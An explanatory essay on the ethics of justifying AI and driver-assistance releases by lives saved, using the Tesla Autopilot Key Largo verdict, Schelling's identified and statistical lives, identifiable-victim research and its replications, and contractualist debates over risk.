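# Statistical lives and identified victims in the case for releasing AI systems

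## The argument from lives saved and the people harmed

The net harm reduction argument is that a release is justified because total harm is lower with it than without it. Developers of AI systems use this argument to defend products that have hurt or killed particular people. A developer can be right that its system prevents more deaths than it causes, while a family is also right that the system killed their relative.

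One such dispute has been in the American courts since 2021. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and holds the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The judge set out the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but it sounded no alert and did not brake. McGee had pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45-mile-an-hour limit for such roads.

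In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash, and the judge upheld the verdict the following February (Carrier Management, 2026). Tesla owed $43 million as its share of the compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, a total of $243 million. The company told Fortune (2025) that the verdict "only works to set back automotive safety" and endangers work on lifesaving technology. Benavides Leon's sister said the jurors had "finally held this company accountable" (The Indiana Lawyer, *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*). Tesla has appealed, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to throw out the judgment (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

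Well before the trial, Tesla responded to newspaper reporting on this crash in *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024), calling it "morally indefensible" to keep such systems from more customers when the data show that they save lives. In April 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that even if the company prevented 90% of the world's million or so yearly road deaths, it "will still get sued for the 10% who did die". Electrek's *Musk falsely claims Tesla FSD is 10X safer than humans* (2026) quotes the post and disputes nearly all of it. Chatbot makers now face lawsuits from families too, including one from a mother who is suing OpenAI over her daughter's suicide, as CBS News reported in *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*.

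### Identified and statistical lives

The vocabulary for this dispute comes from *The life you save may be your own*, in which the economist Thomas Schelling (1968) imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas. Strangers swamp the post office with small change for her. Then the public learns that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate and preventable deaths will rise by a barely perceptible amount, and "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks". The girl's life is an identified life, while the hospital patients' are statistical lives, meaning lives expected to be lost or saved in a population where nobody can say whose they are. Schelling made the donors' choice harder to defend by having their money prolong the girl's life by only a few months.

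Schelling wanted a way to think about public spending on safety. Banzhaf (2014), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life*, credits him with shifting the question from individual lives to risks, hoping to avoid the moral problems of pricing a life, but says the shift only complicated them further. The economist Robert Frank, in a passage reproduced by Econlib, recalls the case of communities that spend millions to reach a trapped miner but refuse to spend $200,000 on a guardrail that would save one life a year. Schelling did not consider this economically irrational, because he thought people place a different value on not abandoning someone in distress.

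Donors know who the girl is before they decide, but when Tesla put Autopilot on sale, nobody could have named the people who would die in crashes involving it. Benavides Leon became an identified victim only after that decision. Most of the people the system saves, if it saves any, are never identified. A driver whose car brakes in time may not know that anything happened. Żuradzki (2018) makes a stronger claim in *The normative significance of identifiability*, that after a mass vaccination there may be no fact of the matter about which particular people would otherwise have died. So a developer who appeals to lives saved is usually weighing people nobody can identify against a known victim.

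Judging a release ex ante means judging it by people's chances at the time of the decision, while judging it ex post means looking at what eventually happens to them. The baseline is the situation the release is compared with when someone says that harm has risen or fallen.

### The argument in four premises

Written out, the net harm reduction argument has four premises:

1. Total harm is lower with the release than without it.
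2. A victim's being identified adds no moral weight.
3. Harm caused to some may be offset by harm prevented to others.
4. A positive balance is enough to justify release.

If all four premises are true, the release is justified, whoever the victims turn out to be. People who reject the conclusion often reject different premises, so it helps to know which premise a particular critic rejects.

Premise 1 is factual but hard to verify, because it rests on a counterfactual safety claim, which is a claim about how much harm would have occurred had the system not been released. Nobody can observe that outcome, so the estimate depends on what is used for comparison. Tesla reported one crash for every 4.85 million miles driven with Autopilot in the last quarter of 2022, one for every 1.40 million miles its drivers drove without it, and one for every 652,000 miles in the United States as a whole in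 2021. Autopilot looks about seven times safer than the national figure and about three and a half times safer than other Tesla driving. Neither ratio isolates Autopilot's effect, because people use it on different roads from those they drive by hand. Electrek adds that Tesla counts only crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or similar restraint, while the national figure includes milder ones.

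The case for premise 2 is simple. In a debate over whether African health budgets should go to preventing AIDS or to treating people who already have it, the bioethicists Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler wrote that "statistical lives saved are just as real as identified lives saved", a line that Żuradzki quotes. Their opponents replied that people who are sick now have a claim in fairness even if prevention would save more lives. Żuradzki examines the main philosophical defences of giving identified people priority and finds them unconvincing. But winning this point does little to help a developer answer a complaint like that of Benavides Leon's family, who said in court that a badly designed product helped to kill her. That complaint does not depend on giving identified people priority, so the family could have made it even if premise 2 were beyond dispute.

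That complaint bears on premise 3. Electrek accuses Musk of conflating crashes that a system fails to prevent, as when another car runs a red light, with crashes that it causes, by its own error or by lulling a driver into inattention. Musk's "10% who did die" are people the technology failed to save. The plaintiffs in the Autopilot cases mostly allege instead that the system did something wrong or that Tesla's marketing led drivers to over-trust it. A rescuer who saves nine people out of ten owes the tenth no apology for saving the others, but it is much less clear that saving nine makes up for running over the tenth on the way.

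Premise 4 is the easiest to overlook, and it is a strong claim. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) quotes the German ethics code for automated vehicles, which holds that licensing an automated system "is not justifiable unless" it promises less harm than human driving. This condition is called a positive risk balance, meaning that an automated system causes less total harm than the human activity it replaces. The quoted sentence makes a positive risk balance necessary for licensing, but it does not establish that it is sufficient, as a developer needs it to be.

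Critics made a similar point after the first known death in a car using Autopilot, in 2016. A columnist in Fortune (2016) fully expected the technology to save more lives than it ended, but still faulted Tesla for becoming defensive instead of reconsidering how it described the system and who could use it. Jalopnik's *It's Not Vehicular Manslaughter If You Criticize Elon Musk's Self-Driving Cars* asked whether this particular life could have been saved if the system had worked differently. Both writers could accept that Autopilot saved more lives than it ended, because they were comparing it with a better Autopilot. A system can be safer than what it replaces and still be worse than its maker could easily have made it.

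### What a net figure leaves out

The philosopher Patrick Lin gave the standard worked example in 2013, when about 32,000 people a year were dying on American roads. In *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier Than You Think*, he supposed that autonomous cars cut the toll by half, to 16,000. Lin pointed out that those 16,000 are unlikely to all be people who would have died without the cars. The cars might save 20,000 people and be implicated in 4,000 new deaths, so the 16,000 would include 12,000 people who would have died either way and 4,000 who would have lived.

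The same fall to 16,000 deaths is also consistent with other divisions. The first and third rows below are calculated from Lin's totals, and the last is a harder case that Lin presents.

| Case | Saved | New victims | Die either way | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new victims | 16,000 | 0 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Lin's example | 20,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
| All victims exchanged | 32,000 | 16,000 | 0 | 16,000 |
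| Lin's harder case | 32,000 | 31,000 | 0 | 31,000 |

The figure "16,000 fewer deaths" is, on its own, consistent with any of the first three rows. It is also the same whoever the 4,000 are. If they are a random draw from everyone who uses the roads, each person's yearly chance of dying in a crash falls from roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, and everyone has reason to welcome the cars in advance. If most of them are pedestrians whom the sensors miss at night, the cars have produced a risk transfer, a change that lowers total risk but raises it for some identifiable group.

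In the harder case, the cars save all 32,000 people who would have died but kill 31,000 others. A thousand fewer people die, but Lin thought we would not be quick to accept the trade. One could demand that the lives saved be at least double or triple the lives lost, but Lin saw no principle for setting the ratio. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith put a similar dilemma to audiences and found them largely unconcerned, as long as more people were saved than killed.

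Lin ended up defending the cars. Lin argued that most road victims are simply unlucky, so there is no reason why those people in particular should die, and it is not wrong if other unlucky people die instead. On this view, nobody has a right not to be an accident victim. The defence works well for deaths that really are a matter of luck, but it is weaker for a death that somebody can trace to a flaw the maker knew about and could have fixed. Lin also conceded that the mathematics would be little consolation to victims' families.

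It can be hard to tell whether the victim of a particular crash would have died without the AI system. The plaintiffs' own expert in the Benavides case accepted that McGee might have been distracted by the phone and hit the SUV even without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. Benavides Leon may have been one of what Lin calls the new victims, or one of those who would have died either way.

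### Three uses of the argument

Developers use the argument when deciding whether to release a system, when persuading a regulator to allow it, and when answering someone it has harmed. Even when the wording is identical, the argument may succeed in one setting and fail in another because the baseline and the burden of proof differ.

The argument from lives saved is strongest when a developer is deciding whether to release a system. At that point, the people who will die if it is withheld and the people who will die if it is released are all statistical lives. Someone who refused to count the deaths from delay would be making the same choice as Schelling's donors, with far more lives at stake. But release and no release are rarely the only options. According to the owner's manual for McGee's car, its steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers switch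 it on along two-lane county roads like the one where Benavides Leon died. If drivers use the system overwhelmingly on highways, as Electrek says they do, a version that worked only there might have kept most of the benefit. An argument for releasing Autopilot therefore doesn't by itself justify releasing it without that limit.

A developer may be right that its product saves lives, but it cannot show this to a regulator while the evidence stays in its own files. Electrek complains that Tesla publishes neither its crashes by severity nor its miles by type of road, and without those figures an outsider could hardly check a claim that its cars save lives. Many vehicle safety regulators also apply a test of unreasonable risk, and a single defect can fail that test even if the product is safer overall.

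The argument is weakest when a victim is asking. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, sets out the two tests Florida courts use for a defective product. One is whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. The other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, so that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Neither test compares the product with having no product at all. National crash rates also don't answer the evidence in this case. The plaintiffs named three things the car lacked: a block on using Autopilot on roads like the one where the crash happened, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The court record also shows that the driver, McGee,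 had run up 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months, and would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and carry on with Autopilot.

Net reasoning does have a place in such a trial if it concerns the feature in question. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the three technologies were not standard in 2019, and that a car built to brake for objects outside its lane would sometimes brake for nothing and be hit from behind. The braking argument compares total harm under two designs of the same car, as the second test requires.

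The force of the argument from lives saved also depends on what the victim is asking for. The plaintiffs tried the case on strict liability, which requires no showing of fault, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) explains in another brief for Tesla. A company could therefore have been right to release a product and still owe compensation to someone injured by a defect in it. Punitive damages, however, depend on outrageous conduct, and evidence that a company was trying to save lives counts against a finding of such conduct. The same evidence can also hurt the company. In Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, a commentator expected the plaintiffs to show the jury Musk's claim that Autopilot is safer than a human driver as a sign of Tesla's callousness about safety.

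Tesla's supporters also make another argument based on total lives saved. Both briefs warn that large awards will scare manufacturers away from safety technology, which would lose what the Chamber calls "countless lives". This argument concerns which legal rule would save the most people, rather than what Tesla owes Angulo and the Benavides family, and a court may well want to consider statistical lives when answering that question. But the argument needs its own version of premise 1, that such awards keep more good designs than bad ones off the market. The Washington Legal Foundation quotes the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who holds that product liability often blocks innovations that would reduce accidents. It doesn't estimate how many lives would be lost because of an award like this one, or how many the award might save by making the next manufacturer more careful.

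## Who counts as identified, and how that affects judgment

Premise 2 of the net harm reduction argument is that being identified gives a victim no extra moral weight. But "identified" covers several situations, which differ in whether and when anyone could learn who the victim is.

### Four levels of identification

Żuradzki separates four levels of identification, and one example can show them all. Five women are in danger. If nobody acts, Alice and one of the other four will die. A rescuer can save Alice or whichever of the other four would have died, but not both.

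If the rescuer helps the others, the victim is Alice, who was identified before the decision. If the rescuer helps Alice, one of the other four dies, and people learn which one only afterwards.

The people who benefit are harder to identify. Suppose the rescuer leaves Alice to die and the other four women survive. None of them can tell whether she owes her life to the rescue. One of them, Barbara, may have had a hidden condition that would have killed her without it. In that case there is a fact about whom the rescuer saved, but nobody can discover it, and Żuradzki calls such a person unidentifiable. If the victim would instead have been determined by pure chance, there is no fact about which woman would have died. Żuradzki calls a life statistical only in this second case. Schelling uses the term more loosely, for any expected death that nobody can put a name to. Below, "statistical" has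 Schelling's meaning unless it is followed by "in the strict sense".

| Level | Among the five women | With a driver-assistance system |
|---|---|---|
| Identified before the decision | Alice, if the rescuer helps the others | Someone the maker knows, before release, that the system will kill |
| Identifiable only afterwards | The woman who dies if the rescuer helps Alice | A pedestrian who dies in a crash after release |
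| Unidentifiable because of ignorance | Barbara, with her hidden condition | A driver who would have crashed without the system, though nobody can find this out |
| Statistical in the strict sense | One of the four, if pure chance would have picked her | A death avoided, with no fact about whose it would have been |

Victims of an AI system are usually identified only after the system is released. A self-driving car crash, for example, leaves a police report and often a log from the car, so the victim's name becomes known.

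The people a system saves are mostly in the last two rows. The nearest thing to a known beneficiary might be a pedestrian for whom the car brakes by itself while the driver is looking at a phone. The log can show that the car braked, but not whether the driver would have looked up in time. Most of the benefit, if there is one, probably can't be traced to a moment like that. A system that keeps a longer distance from the car ahead will prevent some crashes over millions of miles without anyone noticing. Without the system, cars would also have reached junctions a few seconds earlier or later, so different people would have been in the way, and there may be no fact about who. The philosopher Caspar Hare builds a moral argument on this kind of indeterminacy.

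Chatbots differ a little, because a user can report that a conversation stopped a suicide attempt, though even that user can't be sure what would have happened without the chatbot.

Families of the dead will come forward, but most of the people a system saves won't, however many there are. We can't tell from their silence whether the system saves thousands of people or none.

### A group at raised risk

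A developer rarely knows before release whom its system will kill, but it may know what kind of person the system is more likely to kill. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) imagine automated vehicles that halve total road deaths but harm only children getting on or off school buses. They think other groups could also bear more of the risk, including road workers, people with limited mobility and people with darker skin.

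Before release, the schoolchildren are identified as people at risk, but not as victims. Nobody can say which of them will die, though a school could list all the children exposed, and each child's parents could complain in advance that their own child's risk had gone up.

The more concentrated the risk is, the closer this comes to having a known victim. One expected death could be a one-in-ten-million risk for each of ten million road users, a 1% risk for each of a hundred people who work beside one junction, or certain death for one person. *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a continuum of this kind, from small risks spread over a whole population to certain death for every member of a group. The risk to the schoolchildren is somewhere in between.

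What a developer knows about a group also depends on whether the developer investigates. Żuradzki discusses a vaccine that will certainly fail for carriers of a rare gene, whom doctors could find only with a test. Similarly, a carmaker could measure how often its sensors miss people in wheelchairs. If it never does, it can truthfully say that it knew of no group at raised risk, but that's a poor excuse if the measurement would have been easy. The ease of finding out matters in this way under the philosopher Johann Frick's theory of what can be justified to each person.

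### After the first named death

The other hard case is a developer that keeps its system in use after the first death of a named person. Benavides Leon died in April 2019, about three years after the first known death in a car using Autopilot. Did that earlier death make the decision to keep selling Autopilot a decision about an identified victim?

In one sense, a driver's death in 2016 did not make Tesla's next decision one about an identified victim. Nothing the company did next could help or harm that driver, and the people who would die later were still unknown. Keeping a system on sale is a new release decision, and its victims can again be identified only afterwards.

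A named death changes what the developer knows, and may reveal a particular fault. After the first death of a given kind, the developer can no longer call the next one unforeseeable. Koopman and Widen predict that a recognisable pattern of losses will provoke objections if the developer could have avoided it at reasonable cost, even when net harm has fallen.

A death can also be evidence about the overall rate. Koopman and Widen put the American rate at about one death per 74 million miles driven, at a time when robotaxi companies were claiming perhaps one to three million miles each. A fleet exactly as safe as that average would have about a 4% chance of a fatal crash in its first three million miles. A death that early would be a reason to doubt that the fleet was as safe as its maker believed, though a single death couldn't settle the question.

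In both hard cases the developer has reasons to act that don't depend on knowing anyone's name. The schoolchildren's parents can object to a concentrated risk, and the next victim's family can object that the company had been warned.

### What the experiments found

Schelling's example of the girl and the hospitals was an observation about people, and no one tested it systematically for almost thirty years. The tendency to do more for identified people than for statistical ones is now called the identifiable victim effect.

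Jenni and Loewenstein noticed that identified victims differ from statistical ones in several ways at once. News reports describe them vividly, and their deaths are certain unless someone acts. They also make up the whole group at risk. For example, 120 deaths can be everyone on board a particular plane but only a small share of the millions who fly in a year. Finally, decisions about identified victims usually come after the danger has struck, when people are already asking who is to blame.

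Jenni and Loewenstein gave 127 people pairs of scenarios that varied these features one at a time; 86 rated each scenario separately and 41 compared the two directly. Describing a road accident victim as a young secretary on her way to see her parents made no significant difference. People also did not put more weight on helping someone whom a pesticide had already poisoned than on helping someone about to be exposed, and the raters, if anything, preferred prevention.

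People's judgments depended on the share of the group that would be saved. One road safety programme would save 25 of the 50,000 people who died on American roads each year, and the other would save all 25 who died each year at one interchange. Of the 86 raters, 44 rated the interchange programme higher and 13 rated it lower. Among the people who compared the programmes directly and could see that both saved 25 lives, 21 of 41 still chose the interchange programme and 3 chose the national one.

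In a second study, 121 adults at Pittsburgh's airport imagined running a hospital. Some imagined they had refused a treatment with a 0.1% chance of saving a child with lead poisoning. Others imagined they had refused to fund screening when there was a 0.1% chance that any child in the community would be exposed to fatal levels of lead. In both versions a child then died. People felt more responsible for the child in the hospital, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. The effect of the group's share appeared again, though it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and vivid description again had no effect. Jenni and Loewenstein wondered whether the identifiable victim effect might be entirely an effect of proportions.

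Small and Loewenstein (2003) then tried to isolate the effect of identification in a laboratory game, reported in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*. They gave 76 students $10 each and took it back from half of them at random. Each student who kept the money could give some to one who had lost it. Some givers drew their recipient's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it just afterwards. Nobody learned who the recipient was. Givers who drew the number first gave an average of $3.42, while the others gave $2.12.

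A field study with 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh tested the same idea with the housing charity Habitat for Humanity. A letter described four families and said either that the charity had already decided which of them would get a house or that it would decide later. Donors gave an average of $2.93 out of $5 if the charity had decided and $2.33 if it hadn't, although neither group was told which family would get the house. The difference was barely statistically significant. A follow-up survey of 42 students found no sign that the "already decided" letter made people more sympathetic, so the cause remained unclear.

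The best-known experiments came next. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid people $5 for a survey and then invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Some saw a photograph and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, while others read statistics about hunger in Africa. Half of each group first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. This first study had 121 participants, and their average donations were:

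| | Statistics | Rokia |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| After the lesson | $1.26 | $1.36 |

The lesson made people's giving more consistent, but only because they gave less to Rokia. In a second study, with 99 people, it made no difference whether the lesson was worded as "more" for identified victims or "less" for statistical ones. In a third, with 159 people, adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. In the last, 165 people first answered either arithmetic questions or questions about their feelings. Those who had done arithmetic gave less to Rokia, but the type of question made no difference to what people gave in response to the statistics.

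### How well the effect has held up

These results are striking, but they come from small samples, and larger ones have shown a much weaker effect. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results by Lee and Feeley found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which accounts for about a quarter of 1% of the variation in how much people help. The effect was reliable mainly under particular conditions, such as a request for money for a single photographed child living in poverty. The largest studies in the set found almost no effect, and one with 12,802 participants found a correlation of 0.004.

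Maier and colleagues re-analysed the same results, allowing for the chance that journals had published positive findings more readily than negative ones, and their estimate fell to 0.002. They also ran a new version of the Rokia experiment. Identification explained none of the variation in donations (the upper end of the confidence interval was 0.3%), compared with 6% in the original study. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the new experiment as a failure to replicate.

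In another well-known set of experiments, the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov found that a single sick child with a name and a face attracted more help than a group of eight, or than children without names. When other researchers repeated one of these experiments with 1,835 Americans, people offered about the same amount whether or not the children had names, and whether there was one child or eight. This test had a weakness, because the donations were imaginary and capped at $5, and many people offered the full amount.

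The effect of names and photographs on ordinary donations now looks very small and may be zero. These replications didn't test Small and Loewenstein's subtler finding about victims who have already been chosen but are still unknown, so they don't refute it. But that finding rests on two modest studies.

In one famous case, in 1987, Americans sent more than $700,000 to the family of Jessica McClure, a toddler trapped in a Texas well. People tell the story because it was exceptional, and nobody keeps a list of the identified children for whom strangers did nothing.

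A developer who appeals to lives saved is also asking people to compare numbers, which most of these experiments didn't test. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021), which reports ten studies with 9,187 participants, included a comparison between a medical project that could save one identified patient and another that could save three unidentified patients. Participants did not prefer to save fewer identified lives over more statistical ones. They were more willing to save fewer people now instead of more people later, so they weren't simply maximising the number of lives saved.

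Nearly all of this research is about helping people, but a release that kills someone is a case of harm. Żuradzki cites 2014 work by Ritov and Eyal Zamir on policies that benefit some people and disadvantage others, such as affirmative action. Support was lower when the disadvantaged people were identified. This is closer to the question of release, but Żuradzki notes that research has documented the effect less well for harm than for help. The disadvantaged people were also known when participants judged the policy, whereas a crash victim is unknown when a developer releases a car.

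Small and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people were angrier at an identified wrongdoer than at a statistical one, and punished the identified one more harshly. This could matter for AI, since driverless cars replace thousands of unconnected drivers with a single company that everyone can name. It is unclear whether the finding carries over from individuals to companies.

### How much safer people want driverless cars to be

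Survey evidence suggests that attention to known victims is not the main obstacle to accepting driverless cars, because people want large safety gains even when no victim is in view. Koopman and Widen report that a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues found people might tolerate automated vehicles four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement.

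If automated cars did all the driving, the 32,000 yearly deaths in Lin's example would, by these figures, have to fall to between 6,400 and 8,000 for the system to be tolerable, and to 320 for it to be broadly acceptable. Lin's imagined cars, which cut deaths to 16,000, would not meet even the tolerable standard. Koopman and Widen contrast these standards with a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves, which popularised the idea that cars only 10% safer than human drivers should already go on the road. On the same assumptions, there would be 28,800 deaths a year with such cars.

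Some of the extra demand may be caution about measurement. Koopman and Widen point out that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times higher on the most dangerous kinds of road than on the safest. A company could therefore report a fivefold improvement by driving on safer roads, and someone who insists on a margin of four or five might be allowing for that. It's harder to explain a demand for a hundredfold improvement this way. People may also set a stricter standard in a survey than they would apply if a cheap driverless taxi were waiting at the kerb.

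The respondents were judging risk levels and weren't shown a particular victim, so the identifiable victim effect doesn't explain their demands. Those demands count against premise 4, that a positive balance is enough, if that premise is meant to describe what the public accepts.

### Is the concern only a bias?

Some researchers think that concern for identified victims is a mistake. Small (2010) calls the identifiable victim effect perhaps the most telling example of a "sympathy bias", which leads people to spend scarce resources in ways that help fewer people than they could. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene has similarly argued that the preference comes from an automatic emotional response to people who seem close to us.

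This is a debunking argument, meaning one intended to discredit a judgment by explaining where it came from. The explanation here is that people care more about identified victims because their emotions respond to features such as a photograph or a news story. Those features don't affect how much a life matters, so the extra concern isn't evidence that identified victims deserve priority. A developer could add that a jury looking at a dead woman's family has the same bias.

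The usual reply is that the cause of a judgment doesn't settle whether it is correct. Most people's horror at cruelty is also emotional and automatic, but cruelty is still wrong. Debunking a judgment requires showing that it responds to something morally irrelevant, which takes moral argument as well as psychology. Żuradzki, who rejects priority for identified people, agrees that one must settle whether identification matters before trying to "debias" anyone.

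Jenni and Loewenstein make the point more precisely by asking what causes the preference for identified victims. If the cause were vividness, favouring identified victims would make help depend on media coverage, which is hard to defend. The cause they favour, the share of a group at risk, is not a much better justification. A disease that kills everyone in a susceptible tenth of the population kills as many people as one that kills a tenth of everybody, and one can usually redraw the group to make the share look large or small. But they allow that when the people bearing a risk are mostly poor, or all live in one small area, concern about concentration may be concern about fairness. The parents of the schoolchildren could also appeal to fairness.

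The Rokia experiments also show that a finding of inconsistency doesn't establish which judgment is wrong. Small and colleagues accept that there is no correct amount to give, so they can't say whether people give too much to identified victims or too little to statistical ones. People could become consistent by caring less about Rokia or by caring more about the millions of hungry people in the statistics. Viscusi, the economist quoted in the Washington Legal Foundation's brief, has suggested caring more about statistical victims. He argues that if we value identified victims more, we may need to rethink how we value statistical ones, since every victim is eventually identified. A developer could use this argument to ask for more attention to the people its system saves, but the argument gives no reason to pay less attention to the people the system kills.

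The failed replications weaken the debunking argument further. If naming a victim hardly changes what people do, it can't explain much of the opposition to a product. The same results also weaken appeals to common intuition in defence of priority for identified people, since Erlandsson's participants didn't favour the identified patient when more lives were at stake.

A developer who thinks a victim's name is swaying critics can test this by taking the name out of their complaint. Suppose someone demanded that Tesla spend its whole safety budget on the junction in Key Largo, when the same money would prevent more deaths elsewhere. Without Benavides Leon's name, there would be little reason for that demand. The plaintiffs' complaint about where Tesla let drivers use Autopilot would still hold, because an engineer could have made it before anyone had died.

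## Chances or outcomes: what can be justified to each person

Experiments on donors show how people treat identified victims, but not how they should. Żuradzki quotes Brock and Wikler, the bioethicists who wrote about AIDS budgets in Africa, as holding that statistical and identified lives "all have the same equal worth". If they are right, premise 2 is true.

There is a strong case for giving identified victims no special priority. Every statistical death eventually happens to somebody, whose family will grieve as much as any other. An identified victim differs only in that the decision-maker knew who they were when deciding, and it is hard to see how that could make one death worse than another. The economist John Harsanyi thought a public official should decide as though nobody's identity were known, and choose whatever gives each person the best expected result. People who didn't know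 whether they would be the identified victim or one of many statistical ones would want the policy that saved the most lives.

Equal worth fits naturally with an aggregative view, on which the right choice has the best total of benefits and harms. But adding up harms has a well-known problem, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon illustrated with an accident in a television transmitter room. A worker, Jones, is receiving extremely painful electric shocks, and the only way to free him is to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes. If small harms add up without limit, it would be right to leave Jones there if enough viewers would be disappointed, but most people think it would be wrong however many were watching.

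### Scanlon's test

Under Scanlon's own theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object to a principle only because of how it affects them. Objections are compared one against one, and several weak ones cannot be combined to outweigh a strong one. Jones has a stronger objection to being left where he is than any single viewer has to missing part of the match, so he must be freed.

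If the strongest objections on each side are equal, Scanlon breaks the tie in favor of the larger group, so a rescuer should save two people from drowning rather than one. Other philosophers dispute his argument for this tie-break.

When nobody knows how a decision will turn out, "what it does to them" could mean the burdens people end up with or the chances they had when the decision was made. Ex post contractualists compare the burdens. Ex ante contractualists compare the chances, so they discount a possible death by how unlikely it was. Scanlon began with the ex post version and told readers to weigh burdens "leaving aside the likelihood" that any given person would bear them. He later moved to the ex ante version (Suikkanen 2019, *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*).

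### A million children and three vaccines

The standard test case comes from Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and there is capacity to produce only one of these vaccines:

- The sure vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one leg permanently paralysed.
- The risky vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others.
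- The gene vaccine fully protects 999,000 children but is certain to fail for the other 1,000, whom doctors have already identified by their genes.

In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) scores a life in full health at 10, a life with a paralysed leg at 8, and death at 0. The totals in the last row below are based on these scores.

| | Sure vaccine | Risky vaccine | Gene vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
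| Expected deaths | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A child's expected score at the time of decision | 8 | 9.99 | 10 for 999,000 children, 0 for 1,000 |
| Score of the worst-off child in the end | 8 | 0, almost certainly | 0 |
| Expected total | 8 million | 9.99 million | 9.99 million |

On the aggregative view, the risky vaccine and the gene vaccine are equally good, even though doctors know who will die from one of them. Both are better than the sure vaccine.

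Ex post contractualists choose the sure vaccine. A child who dies after receiving the risky vaccine loses 8 points compared with life with a paralysed leg, while a child who receives the sure vaccine loses at most 2 points compared with full health. The child who dies therefore has the stronger objection, even if a million children would have to lose the use of a leg to prevent that death. The chance that the risky vaccine would fail nobody is less than 1 in 10^400, so it is practically certain that at least one child would die. Ex post contractualists reject the gene vaccine for the same reason.

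Ex ante contractualists choose the risky vaccine over the sure one, because 9.99 is better than 8 for every child. But they choose the sure vaccine over the gene vaccine, because with the gene vaccine 1,000 children who could have lived are certain to die, and no other child stands to lose nearly as much from the sure vaccine. Knowing beforehand which children will die reverses the verdict, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

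Premise 2 is therefore false on the ex ante view and true on the other two. Ex post contractualists agree with aggregationists that identifying the victim makes no moral difference, but they reject the vaccine that aggregationists favour, because they deny that benefits to many people make up for a death.

### Choosing for one child

Frick's main argument for the ex ante view starts with a single child, whom Rüger calls Ann. Anyone choosing a vaccine for Ann alone, and caring only about her, would choose the risky one. This would hold even if a paralysed leg made her life only slightly worse, as long as it brought her score below 9.99. The argument then adds more children in the same position, one at a time, up to a million. None of them competes with Ann for anything, so the risky vaccine is still the best choice for her and for each of the others. If Ann dies, the person who chose can truthfully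 tell her parents that the risky vaccine was in her best interest at the time of the choice.

An ex post contractualist has to explain why Ann's death gives her a complaint when a million children took the gamble but not when she took it alone. The obvious answer is that with a million children, somebody was certain to die. Frick replies that no particular child was certain to die. He thinks ex post contractualists combine the weak complaints of different children, each of whom dies in a different possible outcome, into one strong complaint.

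Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, imagines that polluted groundwater will cause every Californian to lose a little finger. A chemical would prevent this but has a one-in-forty-million chance of killing each person. If the state treats all forty million residents, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will die. If Santa Barbara County treats its 450,000 residents, the chance is just over 1%. Steuwer points out an odd consequence: an ex post contractualist who discounts a death by the chance that somebody will suffer it could allow every county to use the chemical but forbid the state to do so, although each resident would face the same risk either way. By the same reasoning, a company might be allowed to launch driverless taxis town by town but not everywhere at once.

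The ex post view may also rule out many ordinary activities. Air travel and large building projects are nearly certain to kill someone, and without them many of the people who benefit would face inconvenience rather than death.

### Someone is certain to die

The ex ante view also has awkward implications. In a case that Steuwer takes from the philosopher Michael Otsuka, a government can stop a deadly comet in either of two ways. With the first, Bob Johnson of Florida will lose a leg. The second will release dust over California that will kill one person with a genetic predisposition and harm no one else. Nobody knows who that person is, so as far as anyone knows, each of forty million Californians faces a one-in-forty-million risk. People accept risks like that to cross a road. If each Californian's complaint is that small, Bob's is stronger than any of theirs, and the government should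 save his leg even though someone in California will die.

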